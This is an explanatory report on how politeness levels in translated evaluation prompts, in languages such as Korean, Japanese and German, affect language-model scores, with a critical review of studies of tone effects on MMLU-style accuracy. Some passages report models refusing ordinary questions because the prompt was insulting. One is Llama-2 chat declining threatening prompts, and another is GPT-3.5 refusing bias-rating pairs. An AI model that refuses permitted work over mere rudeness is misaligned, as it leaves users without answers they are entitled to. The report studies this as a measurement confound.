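# Politeness and Formality in Evaluation Prompts: Effects on Language Model Behaviour and Controls for Comparing Languages

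## How languages mark politeness and why translated prompts must choose a level

Evaluators test language models by sending them prompts and scoring the replies. To test a model in languages other than English, they often translate the prompts. Every prompt has content, which is the request itself, and a register, which is how formally the request is worded. Register ranges from the casual wording of a text message to the formal wording of a court order.

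An English test writer can mostly ignore politeness levels, because a question like "Is a whale a fish?" suits a child, a professor or a machine. A Korean or Japanese writer has to choose a level that fits the writer's relationship to the reader in nearly every full sentence, and a German or French writer has to choose one whenever the prompt addresses the reader. If that choice changes what models answer, a model's Korean and English scores may differ for a reason that has little to do with how well it knows Korean.

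### Formality, politeness and deference

Everyday talk about "polite" prompts mixes up three properties. Formality is how far wording follows the norms of official or written language, whoever is reading. Politeness is wording that softens a demand or shows regard for the person addressed. Deference is wording that places that person above the speaker. One English request can vary each of them alone:

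| Request | Change from the first version |
|---|---|
| Tell me when the library shuts. | None |
| State the hour at which the library closes. | Formality: official wording, still a bare command |
| Could you tell me when the library shuts, please? | Politeness: the question form and "please" soften the demand, in everyday words |
| Tell me when the library shuts, sir. | Deference: "sir" ranks the reader higher, and the command stays bare |

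The last version sounds slightly odd because English speakers who say "sir" usually soften the request too. The three properties tend to rise and fall together in real speech, so a prompt writer who only means to be polite can easily change all three.

### Familiar and polite "you"

Many European languages have two words for "you", one familiar and one polite: *tu* and *vous* in French, *du* and *Sie* in German, *ty* and *vy* in Russian. Linguists call this the T-V distinction, after Latin *tu* and *vos*. Roger Brown and Albert Gilman, who introduced the labels in 1960, explained the choice by power and solidarity. When power is unequal, the person of higher rank may receive the polite form and give back the familiar one. Solidarity leads people who belong together to use the familiar form with each other, while strangers use the polite form.

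Languages with familiar and polite pronouns use them differently. *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, Helmbrecht's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, gives examples. A French son-in-law keeps calling his wife's mother *vous*, where a German one says *du*. Russian speakers can switch from *vy* to *ty* and back within a conversation for effect, but two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot go back to *Sie*. So an evaluator who orders "the formal version" of a prompt in three languages gets prompts that imply somewhat different relationships.

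Leaving out the pronoun does not always avoid choosing a level, since the verb may show it too. In French, "explain" is *explique* to a friend and *expliquez* to a stranger. *MASSIVE* is a dataset of commands to virtual assistants that professional translators translated from English into 50 other languages. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) found that 33 of its 51 languages mark commands on the verb. Eighteen of those have separate singular and plural commands, and in some languages the plural is also the polite form.

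The same paper sorts its languages by how they treat "you", using the atlas's categories. Helmbrecht's own sample of 207 languages stands beside it here:

| Second-person pronoun | Atlas sample | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|
| No politeness distinction | 136 | 4 (by subtraction) |
| Two-way choice | 49 | 21 |
| More than two levels | 15 | 8 |
| Speakers avoid the pronoun to be polite | 7 | 7 |
| No data | – | 11 |

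Hindi has three words for "you", *tū*, *tum* and *āp*, which mark different levels of politeness. In East and Southeast Asia, speakers typically avoid saying "you" to a superior. Speakers of Japanese, Thai or Burmese, for example, use a title or kinship term instead and keep "you" for equals and inferiors.

The two columns differ a great deal. About a third of the languages in the atlas sample have any of these systems, and Helmbrecht puts the share nearer a quarter in a more representative selection. Of the 40 MASSIVE languages with data, 36 do. The languages that companies build assistants for, and that translation vendors can find translators for, come disproportionately from Europe and Asia, where politeness distinctions are concentrated. Register is therefore a problem for nearly every language in a test set like this, even though it affects only a minority of the world's languages.

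But the count covers only pronouns. According to LibreTexts' *Other ways of marking politeness*, thousands of ordinary words in Javanese and Balinese have two or more forms for different levels of politeness. The Balinese word for "cake", for example, is *sanganan* in high style and *jaja* in low. Javanese is one of the MASSIVE languages, and a translator who changes the level of a Javanese sentence may have to replace much of it.

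### Japanese honorifics

An honorific is a word or grammatical form that marks respect. Japanese grammars usually sort theirs into three groups, and the verb "go" shows all of them:

- Polite forms show regard for the listener, whatever the sentence is about. Plain *iku* becomes *iki-masu* (go + polite ending).
- Respectful forms raise the person who acts. Of a teacher's going, a speaker says *irasshai-masu* (go, respectful + polite ending).
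- Humble forms lower the speaker or the speaker's own group. Of one's own going, one says *mairi-masu* (go, humble + polite ending).

A speaker chooses how polite to be to the listener and how much respect to show the person discussed, and the two levels can differ. A student telling a friend that the professor is coming may use the respectful verb but leave off the polite ending, because the professor outranks the student and the friend does not.

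According to LibreTexts, honorific endings of this kind change how the speaker treats someone but not what the sentence claims. This makes it possible to write two prompts that ask the same thing at different levels. Not every form works this way, though. In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Pizziconi discusses a common humble pattern that also implies that the act benefits the person honoured. A student can use it to offer to write down the class's e-mail addresses for the teacher, but cannot naturally use it to offer to write an essay, although the teacher's rank is the same. A prompt writer who uses humble forms only to add respect may therefore also imply something about who benefits.

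### Korean speech levels

Korean speakers mark their relation to the listener in the last syllables of the sentence. Grammarians recognise six sets of endings, or speech levels, each named after its form of the command "do". The table follows Indiana University's *Speech styles in Korean*, with the endings slightly respelled.

| Level | Question ending | Command ending | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hapsyo* | *-(su)pnikka* | *-(u)sipsio* | Formal settings |
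| *hayyo* | *-e/a-yo* | *-e/a-yo* | Most casual talk between adults |
| *hao* | *-o* | *-(si)o* | Military use, letters |
| *hakey* | *-na* | *-key* | Older speakers to younger adults |
| *hay* | *-e/a* | *-e/a* | Close friends, siblings, couples |
| *hayla* | *-nya/-ni* | *-la* | Written prose; talk to children and childhood friends |

In Korean, "Have you eaten?" (*mek-ess-*, eat + past) is *mek-ess-e?* to a friend and *mek-ess-eyo?* to a colleague. To an elder, the speaker would also change the verb. Korean and Japanese both mark respect for the person who acts separately from politeness to the listener. Korean does this chiefly with the suffix *-si-*, which speakers usually add when they use a more polite ending for an elder.

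The *hao* and *hakey* levels are falling out of use. For this reason, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation of Banking App*, reduced the six levels to four categories when generating training requests for a bank's assistant. When ordering translations, it is safer to use the Korean names for the levels because the English names vary between sources. Indiana University's table calls the *hay* level "familiar" and the *hakey* level "intimate", while other descriptions swap the two labels.

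Korean also has several words for "you". *Honorifics and Speech Styles* (2024), a teaching text from Seoul National University, gives five versions of "Is this your book?", using *ne*, *caney*, *tangsin*, *tayk* and *elusin* in rising order of respect. In most of them the verb ending changes too. Speakers often avoid all five and use a title, such as *sensayng-nim* ("respected teacher"), or leave "you" out. The usual equivalent of English "you" is *tangsin*, which works in advertisements and between spouses but can give offence in conversation; "Who are you calling *tangsin*?" is a common retort. A word-for-word translation of an English prompt full of "you" and "your" can therefore sound ruder than the original.

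### Courtesy or obligation

Later writers on politeness, including its critics, start from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 theory. It rests on "face", a person's public self-image, which has two sides. Negative face is the desire to be free from imposition, and positive face is the desire to be liked and approved of. Requests, orders and even thanks can threaten either one, and speakers choose how much to soften the threat. Someone who wants a letter translated can ask baldly ("Translate this"), appeal to positive face ("You're so good at this, translate it for me") or attend to negative face ("Sorry to bother you, could you possibly translate this?"). They can also hint, leaving the request unspoken, or not ask at all. In FitzGerald and colleagues' example of a hint, a user tells a voice assistant "it's cold in here" and the assistant turns up the heating.

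Brown and Levinson gave the choice a simple formula:

W = P + D + R

W is the weight of the threat, P the listener's power over the speaker, D the social distance between them, and R how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. Speakers make more repair when the threat is heavier. English prompts fit this account well, because a prompt is a request and its writer can choose whether to add a repair such as "could you please".

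Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that Japanese honorifics mostly express discernment (*wakimae*), the use of whatever form the ranks and roles of the people present call for. She distinguished this from volition, the strategic politeness that Brown and Levinson describe. A Japanese speaker who says "I'll go" must choose among *iku*, *iki-masu* and *mairi-masu*, none of which is neutral. Yoshiko Matsumoto had made the same point in 1988 with the sentence "today is Saturday", which ends in *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu* depending on the listener. The sentence imposes on nobody, so *desu* cannot be there to soften a threat to the listener's face.

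Defenders of the face theory answered that a superior's power raises W whatever the speaker says. Pizziconi finds this unsatisfying because it does not explain why a remark about Saturday should count as a threat. But Pizziconi also thinks Ide and Matsumoto drew the line between rule and strategy too sharply, since a speaker who follows a norm may do so to make an impression. Evidence from Korean points the same way. *Indexicality and honorific speech level choice in Korean*, a study of about eight hours of natural speech, reports that speakers often alternate between the deferential and polite endings while talking to the same person, whose rank presumably stays the same. Speakers can also use honorifics to insult. In a constructed example from *cokka-sey-yo*, a student paper (Park 2023), a speaker learns that a close friend has already eaten the lunch they were meant to share, and asks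 "Did you eat lunch?" with full honorifics, which make the question sarcastic.

Ide's objection is defensible to the extent that speakers must use *some* level, even if they have some choice about which. This alone complicates comparisons between languages. Between strangers, Japanese listeners expect *-masu* and *desu*, which convey about as much special courtesy as an English sentence without "please", and they notice when these forms are missing. A prompt labelled "polite" therefore adds something to the ordinary wording in English but may be the ordinary wording in Japanese. Two studies can both report a change from neutral to polite even though the changes differ considerably in size.

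### One question in three languages

Take a test item with nothing marked about it: "Is a whale a fish? Explain your answer."

| Level | Translation |
|---|---|
| German, familiar | Ist ein Wal ein Fisch? Erkläre deine Antwort. |
| German, polite | Ist ein Wal ein Fisch? Erklären Sie Ihre Antwort. |
| Korean, *hay* | 고래는 물고기야? 답을 설명해. (*Kolay nun mulkoki ya? Tap ul selmyenghay.*) |
| Korean, *hayyo* | 고래는 물고기예요? 답을 설명하세요. (*… mulkoki yeyyo? … selmyenghaseyyo.*) |
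| Korean, *hapsyo* | 고래는 물고기입니까? 답을 설명하십시오. (*… mulkoki ipnikka? … selmyenghasipsio.*) |
| Japanese, plain | クジラは魚？ 答えを説明して。 (*Kujira wa sakana? Kotae o setsumei shite.*) |
| Japanese, polite | クジラは魚ですか。答えを説明してください。 (*… sakana desu ka. … setsumei shite kudasai.*) |
| Japanese, polite with a respectful request | クジラは魚ですか。答えをご説明ください。 (*… go-setsumei kudasai.*) |

In German, only the instruction changes between the two versions, and the question about the whale stays the same. A German test made up of bare factual questions could therefore avoid choosing a politeness level. In Korean and Japanese the question changes too, even though it addresses nobody. Both translations omit "your", as Korean and Japanese writers normally would. The two higher Korean versions also add *-si-*, which honours whoever does the explaining.

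Some phrasings avoid the usual choice of politeness level. A German form can use an infinitive that addresses no one, as in *Antwort erklären* ("explain answer"). A Korean question can leave out the verb, as in a book title that *Honorifics and Speech Styles* quotes, literally "Your Korean ability?". Exam papers are one of the places where the Korean *hao* ending survives, as in *selmyenghasio* ("explain"), and Japanese papers use *setsumei seyo* for the same instruction. But these phrasings are registers in their own right, which make the prompt sound like a form, a headline or an exam, and few people write to a chatbot that way.

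The English original does not indicate which level a translator should choose. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) used transcripts of TED talks in English and 14 other languages to look for words whose translation depends on earlier sentences. The researchers compared the probability a translation model gave each translated word with and without the preceding sentences. Polite pronouns and honorifics were among the words that gained most from context. Automatic tagging then found more of these words in Korean, and especially Japanese, than in the languages with a T-V distinction. Most test questions have no preceding sentences, so the level in a translated benchmark reflects a translator's habit or a translation system's default unless someone specified it.

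### Where register enters a test

The question itself is only one of the texts in an evaluation that have a level:

- The question, which may come from a translator, an exam paper or a real user, each with different habits.
- The template, the fixed instruction text around every question, such as "Answer with one letter."
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or evaluator sends ahead of the user's message.
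- The model's reply, since a model answering in Korean has to pick an ending just as its user did.
- The instructions to the judge model, if a second language model grades the answers, because those are a prompt too.

The question, the template and the system prompt may not use the same level of politeness. For example, a question in the familiar form can appear inside a polite template, under a system prompt still in English. An odd choice of level in one question affects only that item, and odd choices in opposite directions may partly cancel out. But the template and system prompt accompany every item, so one translator's choice of verb ending in either can shift the whole score for a language.

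## Whether politeness changes accuracy on questions with right answers

A register effect is a change in score that comes from changing only the register of the prompt. It is easiest to look for with multiple-choice questions, because the answer key stays the same however the question is worded and nobody has to judge whether one reply is better than another. Most researchers use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing gets about 25% right.

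Researchers usually call the variable "tone". It includes politeness and deference, but also insults, flattery and threats, which few evaluators would put in a prompt. Results conflict on whether rudeness raises or lowers accuracy. They are more consistent for ordinary courtesy, with "please" rarely changing a score averaged over hundreds of questions by more than about two points.

### Eight levels in three languages

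Most later work starts from *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), in which Yin, Wang and colleagues tested English, Chinese and Japanese. They wrote eight prompts in each language, numbered from 8 (most polite) down to 1 (rudest). Two of the authors drafted four levels, native speakers helped fill in the steps between them, and native speakers then ranked all eight in a questionnaire.

In English, the level 8 prompt opens with "Could you please answer the question below?", level 5 opens with "Please answer", and level 4 is a bare command. The level 1 prompt calls the model a "scum bag" and implies a threat if it gives reasons. The Japanese scale runs from an honorific request (*o-kotae itadakemasen ka*) through the polite *kotaete kudasai* at level 5 and the plain *kotaete* at level 4 to an order with an insult.

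The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models of 2023, in all three languages, and added one open model for each language. The questions also differed by language, with 5,700 from MMLU for English and 5,200 from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, for Chinese. For Japanese, the researchers built JMMLU by translating MMLU and adding questions on subjects such as Japanese history, and used 5,591 of its questions.

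| Test | Model | Level 8 | Level 4 | Level 1 | Highest (level) | Lowest (level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 | 60.02 | 57.86 | 51.93 | 60.02 (8) | 51.93 (1) |
| MMLU | GPT-4 | 75.82 | 79.09 | 76.47 | 79.09 (4) | 73.86 (3) |
| MMLU | Llama-2-70B chat | 55.11 | 51.74 | 28.44 | 55.26 (7) | 28.44 (1) |
| C-Eval | GPT-3.5 | 20.85 | 23.32 | 19.57 | 23.41 (5) | 19.57 (1) |
| C-Eval | GPT-4 | 29.73 | 30.60 | 29.90 | 30.60 (4) | 29.73 (8) |
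| C-Eval | ChatGLM3-6B | 20.58 | 20.28 | 20.67 | 21.54 (6) | 19.35 (2) |
| JMMLU | GPT-3.5 | 49.96 | 50.52 | 44.80 | 51.98 (2) | 44.80 (1) |
| JMMLU | GPT-4 | 71.98 | 73.63 | 71.23 | 73.63 (4) | 71.23 (1) |
| JMMLU | Swallow-70B | 38.23 | 37.40 | 33.30 | 39.30 (6) | 33.30 (1) |

The C-Eval scores look low because the researchers submitted only part of the test for scoring, so the highest possible score is below 100. The scores can be compared across politeness levels but not with scores on the other two tests.

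Yin and colleagues concluded that impolite prompts often hurt accuracy, that very polite ones do not reliably help, and that the best level of politeness depends on the language. The first conclusion holds for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Swallow, which all did worst at level 1. It hardly applies to GPT-4, whose MMLU scores ranged from 73.86 to 79.09 with no steady trend and differed by less than a point between the two ends of the politeness scale. In Japanese, its scores stayed between 71.23 and 73.63.

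The results only partly support the conclusion about languages. GPT-3.5 scored highest at level 8 in English, level 5 in Chinese and level 2 in Japanese, but GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored highest at level 4 in all three languages.

### What changed besides politeness

Each level had only one template per language, so the effect of politeness can't be separated from the effect of the particular wording. In English, GPT-4 scored highest at level 4, which says "Answer the question down below", and 5.2 points lower at level 3, its worst level, which says "You are required to answer" and "You must follow the order". GPT-3.5 scored 1.6 points higher at level 3 than at level 4. If impoliteness caused GPT-4's drop, its score should have been at least as low at level 1, where the prompt contains insults, but it was higher. Testing several templates per level would have shown whether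 the drop came from the level of politeness or the wording of that one template.

The prompts also differ in their instructions about explanations, so they are not matched variants. At level 8 the model may "feel free to" give the number of the answer and does not need to give reasons, while at level 4 it must not give reasons. This difference could affect scores because Yin and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct choice appeared anywhere in the reply. A model that explains itself or mentions several options has more chances to include the right one, and some of their examples of failed replies offer several choices.

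Refusals explain much of the largest drop. Llama-2-70B chat fell from 55.11 at level 8 to 28.44 at level 1, not far above guessing. Its base model, the same network before training to follow instructions and behave acceptably, scored 51.19 at level 1 with slightly adapted prompts. The insulting wording is unlikely to have removed the chat model's knowledge. In one of the published examples, Llama apologises and declines to answer questions that contain threats or derogatory terms. The scoring counts that reply as a wrong answer. The researchers did not report how often this happened, so readers cannot calculate the model's accuracy on the questions it did attempt.

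The distance between levels also differs across the three languages. When Japanese speakers ranked the prompts, the average rank fell by almost exactly one per level, from 7.74 for the most polite to 1.18 for the rudest. English speakers agreed much less, and the average ranks of the four most polite English prompts were all between 5.46 and 6.80. Levels 7 and 5 are about two ranks apart in Japanese and half a rank apart in English.

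The benchmarks differ as well. JMMLU leaves out professional law, US history and several other subjects that the team found unsuited to Japan, and C-Eval shares no questions with the other two. Language, questions and wording change together, so any of them might explain why a different politeness level works best in Japanese.

Comparing levels 5 and 4 within each language avoids most of these problems. The two Chinese prompts differ only in the word *qing* ("please"), which one uses twice and the other omits. The two Japanese prompts differ in whether they use polite or plain forms, a choice every translator of a prompt into Japanese has to make. Across the nine rows of the table, the two levels differ by at most 1.24 points. The more polite level scored higher in five rows and lower in four, and GPT-4 scored slightly higher at the less polite level in every language.

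In one of the same study's two tasks without an answer key, the models summarised 500 news articles in each language. Their similarity to human-written summaries barely changed with politeness, but their length did. GPT-4's English summaries shrank from 68 words at level 8 to 58 at level 2. Here too, the instruction changes along with the tone. The politest prompt is a request for two or three sentences, while the blunter ones include a ban on writing more.

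For the other task, models rated pairs of sentences that were identical except for a word such as "old" or "young", and a pair counted as biased if the two ratings differed. GPT-4 rated 17% of Japanese gender pairs differently at level 4 and 32% at level 1. For Chinese age pairs, the figure rose from under 6% at level 8 to 31% at level 1. But a refusal counted as a separate rating, so refusing only one sentence of a pair counted as bias, while refusing both did not. Yin and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 often refused both sentences at the rudest English level, which lowered its bias score and made the model useless for the task.

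### Two questions in fifty

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported the opposite result, finding that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored higher with ruder prompts. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 questions in mathematics, science and history, along with the answers. They then made five versions of each question by adding short prefixes in different tones, and ran each version ten times. They repeated the test on GPT-4o in February 2026 and published the new scores in a longer paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026).

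| Tone | Example of a prefix | Accuracy, 2025 paper | Average right out of 50 | Accuracy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | 80.8% | 40.4 | 82.2% |
| Polite | "Please answer the following question:" | 81.4% | 40.7 | 81.8% |
| Neutral | None | 82.2% | 41.1 | 80.4% |
| Rude | "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" | 82.8% | 41.4 | 80.6% |
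| Very rude | "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" | 84.8% | 42.4 | 82.6% |

The four-point gap between very polite and very rude prompts in the first test amounts to two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar found it highly significant, with a p-value that rounds to zero, because their paired t-test treated each run as an observation. It compared ten accuracy scores for one tone with ten for another, and every run used the same 50 questions. Such a test can show that GPT-4o would probably score about the same if given these questions again. Testing whether rude prompts would also do better on different questions requires treating each question as an observation. That gives 50 observations per tone, and most of them are the same for both tones.

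One of the 2025 results reversed when the test was repeated, despite its small p-value. In 2025 very polite prompts scored significantly below neutral ones (p = 0.0024), but in February 2026 they scored significantly above them (p = 0.023), on the same questions and nominally the same model. Accuracy no longer rose steadily with rudeness, and the lead of very rude prompts over very polite ones shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, or the original ranking may have been due to chance. The two researchers now describe GPT-4o's sensitivity on these questions as weak or noisy.

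The prompts in this study were also less rude than their labels suggest. The same instruction precedes every question in every tone, and it includes the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question," so even a very rude prompt makes a polite request before the insult. This may be one reason the result differs from the earlier one for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Dobariya and Kumar also point out that "You poor creature" is much milder than "scum bag" with a threat.

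### Flattery and threats against ordinary courtesy

In a larger test in the 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added two tones, sycophantic and threatening. In one flattering prefix, they tell the model that its "wisdom and logic are beyond question". One of the threats is "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." They tested GPT-4o and three low-cost models from 2025: GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

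Two months later the pair ran the same 570 questions on the same models for another paper, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. This time all prefixes were similar in length (18 to 25 words), and the models had to reason step by step before answering. The last column of the table includes only the very polite, polite and neutral prompts.

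| Model | Paper | Highest | Lowest | Spread, all seven tones | Spread, very polite to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May | Neutral, 81.3 | Threatening, 79.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | July | Rude, 89.0 | Neutral, 87.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | May | Neutral, 82.4 | Threatening, 71.2 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | July | Very rude, 87.0 | Polite, 86.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May | Threatening, 90.7 | Neutral, 89.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
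| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July | Neutral, 90.1 | Rude, 87.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | May | Polite, 73.0 | Sycophantic, 60.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | July | Neutral, 88.3 | Rude, 85.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The large effects in the May paper come from extreme tones. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points under threats. Flash Lite lost about 10 under flattery, nearly 7 under threats and 4 under the strongest insults. The Flash Lite figures deserve more trust than most in this literature. That model gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, which ruled out a test on runs, so the May paper uses McNemar's test instead. This test considers only the questions that the model got right under one tone and wrong under the other, and checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction. It found no significant difference between the ordinary polite tones and neutral.

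Threats and flattery are also rare outside experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, sorted users by how they addressed the AI:

| How users addressed the AI | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Blunt (terse commands, no softening) | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

For an evaluator who wants to know how a model serves real users, the differences between blunt, neutral and polite prompts therefore matter far more than the differences at the ends of the scale.

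The May paper reports effect sizes in a form that can mislead. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, threatening prompts beat neutral ones by 1.3 points, with Cohen's *dz* of 1.6, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. This measure divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

*dz* = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences = 1.32 / 0.82 ≈ 1.6

The runs being compared use the same questions and barely vary, so even a small average difference produces a large *dz*. With the threats, Flash answered seven or eight more of the 570 questions correctly.

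The results by subject also call for caution. Dobariya and Kumar found a significant tone effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39 of the 57 subjects. The most sensitive were professional law, formal logic and high-school physics, macroeconomics and mathematics, where accuracy differed by 18 to 23 percentage points between the best and worst tones. Each subject had ten questions, so this gap amounts to about two questions. Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that samples this small offer weak support for claims about individual subjects.

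In July the large swings disappeared. The best tone had changed since May for all four models, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the neutral prompt went from worst to best. GPT-5-nano, which had lost 11 points under threats, now scored within a tenth of a point of its maximum when threatened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against treating any single tone effect as a robust property of language models, and these two papers illustrate why.

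Several things changed between May and July, so the improvement has no single explanation. In the May test, neutral prompts had no prefix and flattering ones had a prefix of two or three sentences, so length varied along with tone. The step-by-step instruction probably contributed more to the improvement. Flash Lite's neutral score rose from 71% to 88%, and a model that works through a question may be less affected by the prefix.

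The July prefixes also change more than tone. The polite one asks the model to consider the question "carefully", while the rude one tells it not to "give any extra text", which conflicts with the instruction to reason step by step. With the rude prefix, Flash Lite got 25 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with the neutral one. In about 20 of them it picked a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. The net loss was 17 questions, so it must also have answered about eight correctly that it had missed with the neutral prefix. A polite request to be quick might have lowered its accuracy just as much as a rude one.

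### More questions per subject

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used a design better suited to testing whether politeness changes accuracy. They reused the "poor creature" and "so kind" prefixes on 1,446 MMLU questions in six subjects, with 135 to 500 questions per subject. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, which were released between July 2024 and April 2025.

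For each question they averaged ten runs under each tone and subtracted one average from the other. If *dᵢ* is the difference for question *i* and there are *N* questions, the effect and its 95% interval are:

Δ = (*d₁* + *d₂* + … + *d_N*) / *N*, with interval Δ ± *t* × *s* / √*N*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between questions, and *t* is close to 2 for samples of this size. The interval reflects how much questions differ from each other, so it gives some information about questions outside the test, which an interval based on repeated runs does not.

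The next table gives differences in percentage points, and an asterisk marks an interval that excludes zero. The science subjects are anatomy, astronomy and college biology. The humanities are US history, philosophy and professional law.

| Model | Subjects | Neutral minus very rude | Very polite minus very rude | Very polite minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Science | +1.38 | +1.39* | +0.02 |
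| GPT-4o mini | Humanities | +1.08 | +0.53 | −0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Science | +0.85 | +1.16 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Humanities | −0.46 | +0.30 | +0.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Science | +0.77 | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Humanities | +1.94* | +1.44* | −0.49 |

Insults lowered these models' scores by about a point on average, and extra politeness made no clear difference. Of the 36 comparisons by subject that involve very rude prompts, the other tone scored higher in 27 and the very rude one in only five. Rude prefixes of the same kind seemed to raise GPT-4o's score by four points on 50 questions.

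The evidence for effects in particular subjects is weaker. In philosophy, neutral prompts beat very rude ones by 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Llama. Llama also scored 1.9 points lower in professional law when the prompt was rude, and GPT-4o mini scored 2.1 points lower in philosophy when the prompt was very polite. These are the only four significant results among 54 comparisons by subject, and a 5% threshold would produce two or three on average even if tone had no effect. Cai and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, although they tell readers to keep it in mind.

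They conclude that significant effects appear only in the humanities, but their own figures for whole domains include a significant effect in science, the 1.39 points for GPT-4o mini. The humanities also had more than twice as many questions (1,015 against 431), which makes it easier for a small effect to reach significance there. A few of the printed intervals cannot be right. For Llama in anatomy, for example, the estimate is +1.73 and the interval runs from −3.25 to 3.75, although an interval of this kind should be centred on the estimate. These problems don't change the overall finding that effects are small, but I would not choose different prompts for philosophy and biology based on these results.

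### Single questions and averages

Average accuracy can stay the same even when a prompt's wording changes the answers to individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in versions from the summer of 2024, answer every question 100 times with each opening. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard even for people with doctorates in the field.

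Changing the opening shifted GPT-4o's share of correct answers by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The researchers list the ten largest shifts in each direction, and the smallest of these twenty is 22 points. These are the extremes from 198 questions, so the shift on a typical question was smaller, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce shifts of 60 points in samples of 100.

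The changes largely cancelled out. For each model, the researchers counted the questions it got right all 100 times, at least 90 times and at least 51 times. For GPT-4o, the two openings differed by no more than four percentage points on any of these counts, and none of the differences was significant. For GPT-4o mini, "please" was ahead by 6.6 points on the 51-times count and made practically no difference on the other two. Removing an instruction about the answer's format had a larger effect, lowering the share of questions answered correctly every time by about 9 points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini.

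The large shifts on certain questions may not be effects of politeness. Meincke and colleagues published question-by-question results only for "please" against "I order you", so the published results don't show whether a rewording with no change in politeness would have moved those questions less. Whatever their cause, the shifts are a problem for comparing languages question by question. They can cancel out in a total score over hundreds of questions, but not in a list of the questions a model gets right in English and wrong in Korean, and some questions may be on that list because of the wording.

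To find out whether politeness does more than other superficial changes, one would vary both on the same prompts. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, built a benchmark that does this with three families of changes:

- Social register: eleven levels of politeness, which include greetings, hedges, thanks and negative framing.
- Surface noise: irregular spacing, punctuation and capital letters.
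- Structural rewriting: longer or shorter versions of a prompt, and questions turned into commands or the reverse.

The study applied the changes to 96 prompts, mostly factual questions with open answers, and tested eleven models. These include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the first half of 2026.

The benchmark measures how much a model's replies change when the prompt is altered, not whether they are right. It compares the reply to each altered prompt with the reply to the original, separately using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning. Each prompt's score is the root mean square of the changes across all alterations, and ranges from 0 (no change) to 1.

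| Model | Change in wording | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

All three models reworded their replies a great deal but changed the meaning much less. The headline scores pool the three families of prompt changes, so they cannot show whether politeness disturbs a model more than stray spaces do. The scores probably also include some ordinary variation, because commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even when set to be as deterministic as possible, as they were here. In the July test by Kumar and Dobariya, GPT-4o's neutral score ranged from 86.8% to 89.1% over ten runs with the same setting. Omar and colleagues do not measure this variation by repeating the original question. They compare the reply to each altered prompt with a single original reply.

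### Newer models and other languages

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how politeness affects accuracy in any model released since the middle of the year. The July study by Kumar and Dobariya is the newest that measures accuracy directly, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. The closest study of newer models is *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which examines tag questions like the one in its title and includes Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in its July 2026 panel. But it sorts replies into yes, no and hedging, so it measures how readily a model agrees with a leading question, not how often the model is correct.

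Dobariya and Kumar's second paper reports that GPT-5-nano's accuracy on MMLU varied by 11 points across tones. The same paper calls more advanced models impervious to tone, because GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone on the 50 questions, but those questions were too easy for it to show an effect. Dobariya and Kumar had suggested more cautiously in 2025 that such models may be able to ignore tone, and this fits the finding that GPT-4 was steadier than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A useful test of current models would need questions that they still miss fairly often.

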